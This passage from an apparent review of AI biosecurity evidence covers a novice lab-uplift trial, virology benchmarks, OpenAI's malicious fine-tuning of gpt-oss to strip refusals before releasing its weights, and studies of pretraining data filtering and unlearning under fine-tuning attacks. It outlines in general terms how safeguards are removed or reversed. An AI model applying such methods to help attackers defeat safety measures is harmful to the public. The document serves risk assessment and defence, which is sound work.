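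The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. Participants in both groups attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The model group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (separate filters that block hazardous exchanges) switched off. The internet group could search the web and watch videos, but the organisers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning their group, so that skill with chatbots would not decide the outcome.

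The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and the other two tested measuring skills. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

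Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result showed no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that models don't help.

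The other results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which is significant taken alone, though it is one of many comparisons. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But someone who gets further at the start of a task has a better chance of completing every later step, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence.

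Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. They chose this analysis after the trial because low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the result calls for some caution. Still, 1.4 is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and the trial provides fairly good evidence against an effect much above 2.6.

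The 5.2% and 6.6% are not a beginner's chances of making a dangerous virus. A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one process. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

### What models and novices can do on paper

Models of the same generation looked far more capable on written tests. The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio created to measure how much practical help a model can give with virology experiments. A typical question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements about it, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows expertise that would be relevant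 to misuse, but not that a model can guide someone through an attack.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the leading model in 2025 beat 94% of them. *RSP Evaluations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, which they presumably would do at work. But the gap is too wide for these limits to explain all of it.

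These scores are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how beginners perform when they use models. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments answered questions from eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some tasks involved programming and allowed up to 13 hours. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores existed for four of the sets, and beginners with models scored higher than the experts on three of them.

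This effect is far larger than the laboratory trial's and is statistically solid, but some of it follows almost automatically from the models' test scores, because a beginner who copies answers from a model that outperforms experts on a multiple-choice test will outperform them too. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were sometimes overruling correct answers or wording their requests poorly. The 4.16 figure shows that beginners can get expert-level answers from a model when someone else has written the question.

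The design also had weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, so their access to a model for each task was not random. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack. A few found questions from two of the public tests online. None of these weaknesses seems likely to explain a fourfold difference.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

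*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The obvious explanation is that physical work requires manual skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. How healthy cells look and how to avoid contaminating them are easier to show than to describe in text.

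But there are at least three other reasons, and none of them involves the hands.

Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test in precise technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is part of the explanation, along with beginners' inability to recognise a wrong answer. The hackathon participants had the same problem with Llama 2. In the laboratory trial, people who used models more didn't do measurably better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

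A test also gives marks for each question, whereas an experiment usually needs every step to work. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model's advice is right 90% of the time on each. The model would score 90% on a test of the individual steps but get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A beginner who can't spot the mistakes would then fail in most attempts, even if they followed the advice perfectly.

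The models were often wrong. They gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but recommended incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because AI companies are much better at correcting a model's factual errors than at giving its users manual skill.

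### From mid-2025 models to later ones

In the laboratory trial, the best models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers off, didn't turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. This doesn't rule out that later models could. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, citing newer systems with specialised biological tools and users who are getting more practice.

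There is now some direct evidence that choosing the right materials has become less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models advise more accurately than mid-2025 ones and choose the right materials in a case where an older model chose wrongly. In 2025, the model group and the internet group had about equal trouble with that choice. If the model group now chooses correctly and the internet group does not, a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger difference between them.

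How much larger depends on what stops people next, and experts still disagree about that. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. Results from the trial's internet group partly support their argument. More than half of these beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher or chatbot, although experts had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only five of the 76 completed all the core tasks, so the later ones stopped nearly everyone, whether because of lack of skill, lack of time or bad information.

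More accurate advice also does not necessarily lead to more successful experiments. Testing whether it does requires a trial in which beginners use the newer models in a laboratory, and no such trial seems to have appeared by early November 2026. In June 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, largely because the evaluations measured too little. It also found that physical trials were probably necessary to answer the sceptics. The 2025 trial partly met that need for one generation of models. Eight weeks of laboratory work, plus months of recruitment and analysis, is a long time compared with the gap between model releases, so evidence of this quality will probably always describe models that newer ones have replaced.

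That delay matters less for open weights. Published models lag the best hosted ones, so a trial of the leading hosted models also shows roughly what people will be able to download a little later. The beginners tested in 2025 used models comparable to ones that can probably be downloaded by now. The trial may therefore describe today's open-weight models better than today's hosted ones, at least as a lower bound.

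### What the trials leave open about published weights

These trials estimate the uplift that a model gives over the internet alone. The decision to publish depends on the marginal risk of publishing a model rather than hosting it, and none of the trials compared a published model with a hosted one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out how to study this. "Foundation model" is a broader term that includes large language models. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University and others, summarises roughly as follows:

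1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on misuse, including biological weapons, and judged the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. They thought that people disagreed partly because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. They considered the marginal risk low for some kinds of misuse, but thought the evidence on biology was too thin to tell whether it was low there too.

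The later trials provide some of this evidence. Their internet-only groups give direct measurements for the second step, at least for the tasks they cover, and these are good by the standards of the field. The groups with unrestricted models provide half of the comparison needed for the fourth step, by showing what an attacker might do after removing the safeguards. The other half would be the same task with a hosted model whose safeguards are working. If people did equally well with both models, publishing the weights would add little as long as the hosted service stayed available.

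Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards on, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Removing the safeguards would have helped them very little with questions like these. But the test questions had legitimate uses, and someone openly asking for help with a weapon would presumably be refused more often. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had introduced stricter filters. A hosted model's developer can also ban suspicious users, and no trial has tried to measure how much that deters people.

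In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't systematically compare an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models. A trial designed to make such a comparison would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the best model already available for download, and one with the internet and the new model. The difference in results between the last two groups would measure what the new model adds.

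## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before releasing its weights

OpenAI made a partial version of this comparison in the summer of 2025, using written tests instead of human participants. It was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model with about 117 billion weights, and of a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. To simulate an attacker, some of its researchers trained a near-final copy of the larger model to be as capable at dangerous biology as they could make it. They then compared it with human experts, OpenAI's hosted model o3, and three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

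In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the procedure malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had estimated the harm from open releases from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that refusal rates describe only the published version of a model, and a determined attacker would use a modified one.

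OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the weights on 5 August, gives the two questions the company wanted to answer: whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get anyway. OpenAI started treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, so its best models were already at or near that level.

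### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. That budget is at least 50,000 times what the organisers of the 2023 hackathon spent tuning Llama 2 for virology.

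The researchers modified the model in three ways. First, they removed its refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the responses the trainer wants, in this case compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Second, they trained it to make better use of a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. Third, they trained it on biology tasks, including finding mistakes in protocols, the written instructions for laboratory experiments. Early results had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding these mistakes.

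Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. The biology training, the only part that needs specialist data, contributed less. This suggests that more training of the same kind wouldn't have made the model much more dangerous, but also that an attacker with far less money could have achieved most of the improvement.

OpenAI published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights to itself.

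### What the tests measured

The researchers relied on four main biology tests. The expert scores below come from groups of specialists who took the same tests. Some are 80th-percentile scores, meaning that four in five of the experts scored no higher.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
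| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that normally come from experience in the field | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Corrections to errors in published protocols | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
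| TroubleshootingBench | Corrections to errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

Scores changed most on the questions that require long written answers. These questions cover the same five stages as OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, and another language model grades the answers against a rubric that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version scored higher than the experts. Refusals probably account for nearly all of the difference between the two versions, so testing only the published one would have been misleading. The other open models did about as well as the modified version once OpenAI had got round their refusals.

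The experts scored only 20%, which is oddly low. The rubric may have rewarded more detail than a person would write in one sitting, which would favour language models because they write a lot. Beating the experts on this test is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than it sounds.

OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the 80th-percentile expert on the Tacit Knowledge questions, and that none beat the consensus of experts. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 in the research paper, but o3 ranked first in the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss. A gap that small doesn't matter much. A more basic problem with the test is that knowledge someone can put into a multiple-choice question is no longer entirely tacit.

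All the models scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on ProtocolQA, a test of debugging protocols. Each of its 108 questions describes a published protocol containing a serious mistake, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the protocol. The modified gpt-oss fell short despite being trained specifically for this skill. OpenAI had blocked websites that could give away the answers. An attacker would face no such block, but it was reasonable because the test is meant to represent problems whose solutions aren't online.

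OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this test. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used and that could not be found on the web, with three questions about each. Twelve other experts answered the questions to set a baseline. All the models again scored below it, and o3 scored highest among them. But gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, both before and after modification. This result is the clearest exception to the claim that the release added little.

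OpenAI also tested the models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Every model scored above the human average of 40%. SecureBio then ran four tests of its own, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On average across these four tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The models' weakness at debugging matters for real risk. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners got wrong advice from language models and couldn't tell it was wrong. A model that describes a process fluently but can't diagnose a failed experiment would leave such a person stuck. Still, the tests cover only the verbal part of laboratory work, and most of them substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones.

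### The two findings behind the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after malicious fine-tuning. The modified model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the modified gpt-oss on most of the tests, so publishing gpt-oss wouldn't give people a much more capable model than they could already download.

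The comparison with o3 depends on the judgement that o3 was below High. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and one of the outside reviewers, noted that o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so much of the reassurance rested on its 108 questions about faulty protocols. OpenAI was advised to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it matches real troubleshooting imperfectly, but refused because no other test gave the same signal. The conclusion is slightly better supported with the addition of TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

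The comparison also used a version of o3 without refusals, which OpenAI treated as the most an attacker could get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. The public did not have this version, so an attacker using o3 had to deal with refusals and monitoring that an attacker using gpt-oss did not. A lower score than o3's is therefore evidence about what gpt-oss can do, but not about how much risk publishing it adds compared with hosting it.

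If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk from existing open models. The researchers didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, and in most tests those models had no browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with these models. This underestimate strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do.

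A more awkward problem is that the assessment of marginal risk depended on when OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally better than the unmodified DeepSeek model. During the testing, two other Chinese companies published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added these models to the comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Their publication lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss without making gpt-oss any safer. If OpenAI had finished its tests earlier, the same model might have looked like a clearer advance.

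### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers also saw unpublished details of the training data and spent an hour asking the researchers questions. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training on protocol debugging and a new test of it, replaced an outdated virology test, and reported failures caused by refusals separately from those caused by missing knowledge. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, then retested all the models. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four biology tests METR cited on which o3 hadn't exceeded an expert baseline, so an error there could have changed the result.

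METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but didn't say what they are or how it chose them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

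During the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review METR's account before publication. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its involvement isn't an endorsement of the release.

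One rejected recommendation would have addressed the missing comparison between published and hosted models. A reviewer suggested counting hosted models' refusals as failures, to see how much an open model could help where hosted models refuse. OpenAI declined because its earlier testing had found that hosted models answered nearly all the harmless substitute questions. That may have been true of the models it tested, but SecureBio has since reported that two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in parts of its test suite. They scored well on the questions they answered. A comparison that counted refusals as failures would now probably show a considerable advantage for an open model without safeguards.

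### How hard OpenAI tried

A test like this can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the modified gpt-oss had crossed the High threshold, that would have settled whether it was dangerous. Because it didn't, readers have to decide whether the model had reached its limit or the researchers stopped too early. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had no commercial reason to continue testing.

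The effort seems to have been serious. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and some of the biology data required more expertise than a novice has. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so large hidden gains were unlikely. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at the same question gave no further improvement.

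But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their dataset was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill. They gave the model simple tools, and cooperating agents or specialist software might have helped. An attacker might also gain something by training the model on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described OpenAI's effort as low to moderate in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He thought that OpenAI had done a reasonable job at that level of effort but hadn't ruled out High capability. He guessed that gpt-oss had about a 25% chance of deserving the High label in retrospect, and that o3 had a 35% chance. His estimates show that an informed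 reader considered both models close to the threshold.

METR also pointed out that OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker but didn't consider cases such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with malicious intent could download those weights without paying for the retraining, and OpenAI could do nothing about it. Fine-tuning methods will also improve, and the gpt-oss weights will still be available when they do.

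Other readers thought OpenAI's tests made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said the model had been tuned to do well on benchmarks, did worse on private tests, and invented facts so often that it posed next to no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible but added that competing open models were probably tuned the same way. OpenAI's figures support the complaint about accuracy. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 17% of one set of factual questions correctly and 78% incorrectly. Web access would correct some of these errors.

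### How small increases accumulate

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small capability increases, each acceptable when compared with existing open models, could eventually take open models to High capability or beyond.

Suppose that each new open model scores 4 points higher than the best one before it, which is about the lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide, so each developer could honestly report that its model was barely distinguishable from what was already available. Three such releases would raise the best open model's score on ProtocolQA from the median scientist's score to the consensus score. Five would add 20 points without any developer having decided to release a model that far ahead of the last.

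OpenAI's High level is supposed to prevent this, because it stays fixed whatever competitors release. In principle, a developer applying both of OpenAI's tests would stop at High even if a rival had already passed it. METR's unanswered request matters because outsiders can't easily enforce a secret limit that depends on a holistic judgement, and a company under pressure could reinterpret it. Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology, but thought the overall level of risk mattered more if the aim was to avoid a race to the bottom.

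The usual reply is that one developer achieves very little by withholding its weights. If OpenAI had withheld the gpt-oss weights, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking instead, and everyone else would have lost a useful model. This argument is strong when applied to a single decision in August 2025, and OpenAI's results mostly support it.

The argument that a release makes no difference because similar models are already public has limits. Two models with equal test scores aren't necessarily equally useful to an attacker. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, whereas DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need much more hardware. Wallace and colleagues mention that their scores leave out how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. Every developer can also make the same argument by pointing to the others' models. Each can be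 right about its own release while the models they publish together keep getting more capable.

Greenblatt tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss, although he guessed that it would cause roughly 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, even with similar models available. He thought the number would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only company publishing such models. He expected the release to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, partly by helping safety research at his own organisation and others like it. He was reluctant to endorse it strongly because of the deaths he expected it to cause.

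### Use of the method since

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would test their models with malicious fine-tuning before publishing the weights. Part of the method has since been applied to hosted models. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to both the launch candidate and a version that doesn't refuse. That is a sensible test for a hosted model, but a developer of open weights would also have to train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which requires biology data and a capable training team. Surveys of developers' evaluations are a better guide than OpenAI's example to how many developers run comparable tests.

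Anyone repeating the test now would also face a harder decision about whether to release the weights. SecureBio reports that the leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving, and open models have tended to follow the leaders within months. In 2025 OpenAI could say that experts were still better at debugging protocols, and that it considered a stronger hosted model to be below High. Neither comparison will be reassuring for long. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They thought safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological threats.

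## Removing dangerous biology from the training data

The hackathon organisers and OpenAI's testers both started with a model that already knew a good deal of virology, so much of their work was getting it to answer. If a developer keeps hazardous biology out of the training data, an attacker can't uncover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals and has to teach it the subject first. The essayist who criticised the hackathon had suggested roughly this approach in 2023. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it on language models that they trained from scratch. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

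### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues used biology close to the dangerous topics as a harmless stand-in for weapons information. They measured models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The test's creators had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics and a larger set on general biology, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove and what to keep.

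The filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had picked out of the papers, and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed. A small language model trained as a classifier could then check whether each remaining document was really about the topics in question. The keyword search took very little computation and left the slower classifier only a small share of the text to process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost among the obstacles to filtering, but this pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

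In tests, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant papers, but around half of what it flagged was harmless, and its list included terms as ordinary as "memory B cells". The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. Their weak filter used the classifier in a shorter final phase, when developers train a model on higher-quality text, so it kept some harmless documents that the strong filter removed.

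Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). As a control, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text. They included some harmless documents twice in the filtered data to replace the text they had removed, so any gap in knowledge should come from the missing documents and not from less training.

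### What the filtered models knew

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while guessing at random scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed three other language models the answers without the questions, and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%. In another version, where the models judged each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%, no better than guessing.

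The ten points above chance on the first version may come from test-taking tricks that survived the clean-up, or from knowledge that slipped through the filter. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests alone doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When the researchers gave one of each nearly 99,000 practice questions in the same format, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

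General ability hardly changed. The average score on four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

Even the unfiltered model did fairly poorly, though. It scored 43% on the 868 questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size, scored 65%. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small, lightly trained model from learning a subject. Doing the same for a model trained on many times more text is probably harder.

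### Teaching the model what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning their models on text about the excluded topics. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of chosen topics. Circuit breaking is one of a family of methods, often called unlearning, that try to suppress knowledge after training. It did about as well as filtering before any attack, but filtering's protection lasted more than ten times longer under fine-tuning. This fits earlier work, in which methods applied after training failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Filtering probably lasts longer because the other methods mostly hide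 knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it.

The same difference appeared with harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject. This is an advantage of filtering for open-weight models, because many users fine-tune them for legitimate work and could otherwise restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

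Ten thousand steps is still not much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a 10,000-step run at about $50 in rented computing power. It treats that many steps as enough to recover what the filter removed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that point. The cost of full recovery is therefore uncertain, but computing power probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

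O'Brien and colleagues expect the obstacle for attackers to be getting the data. Making the WMDP collections and questions cost over $200,000, and they think an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to get good hazardous text. They didn't test how far the result depends on the quality of the text. Their argument is plausible for a lone beginner, since someone with the expertise to choose the right material needs the model less. It is weaker for attackers as a group, because one capable person could retrain the model and share it, just as people already share copies of models with the refusals removed.

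### Finer filters and active suppression

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to learn much dangerous biology, so they instead removed medicine from the training data and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

They also removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shows why this might matter. OpenAI trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from the few scraps of French in them. A filter that judges whole documents will miss such scraps unless it also removes a lot of harmless text.

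After word-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document-level filtering. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, and the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a model's internal response to a topic towards random noise. Training a word-filtered model to match an unfiltered one took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document, so the tenfold advantage they found over a different unlearning method does not hold for filtering in general.

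Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words from the training data made models better at recognising medical questions they should refuse. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen the protection from filtering. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, then used some of them in a separate step, after every 50 ordinary ones, that made the model worse at predicting medical text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea, mixing false biology into the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi's method worked much better. The table shows how much medical text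 models with about a billion weights needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Word-level filtering | 230,000 | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

Suppression had only a threefold advantage over document filtering in the smallest model, so suppression seems to improve with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. Suppression did little damage to the models' general ability.

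The first row is less encouraging. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined recovery. A model gets better at predicting medical articles as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs the facts to answer questions. The models also differed in size, and the filters removed different subjects. The number of tokens a model resists therefore means little without a description of the test used to measure recovery. By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, even the best method in the table failed after about two million tokens, which is not much text.

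Filtering also has the practical drawback of withholding the removed knowledge from every user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this, in which networks are trained with separate modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module left a model that performed much like one trained on filtered data. One training run can therefore produce several versions, and producing five this way costs a fifth as much as training five separate models on filtered data. A developer could publish the version without virology and keep the complete one for vetted users.

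### Text that the model can look up

A model trained on filtered data can still use information about the excluded topics if it is given that information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about these topics, then asked their own models the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could fetch such text, so publishing a filtered model doesn't guarantee that it will lack this information when people use it.

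Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even when given text that contained the answer. This combination gave the best overall protection, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

It is hard to say how much of the lost ability a search tool would restore. The researchers wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph. That is much easier than combining dozens of papers or working out why an experiment failed. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the information could read it without a model's help. This is a good point about a single paper but a weaker one about scattered sources, since collecting and explaining them is much of what people fear a model would do for an attacker. OpenAI's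 test of gpt-oss suggests that search matters more for capable models, because browsing was one of the two changes that most raised the model's scores.

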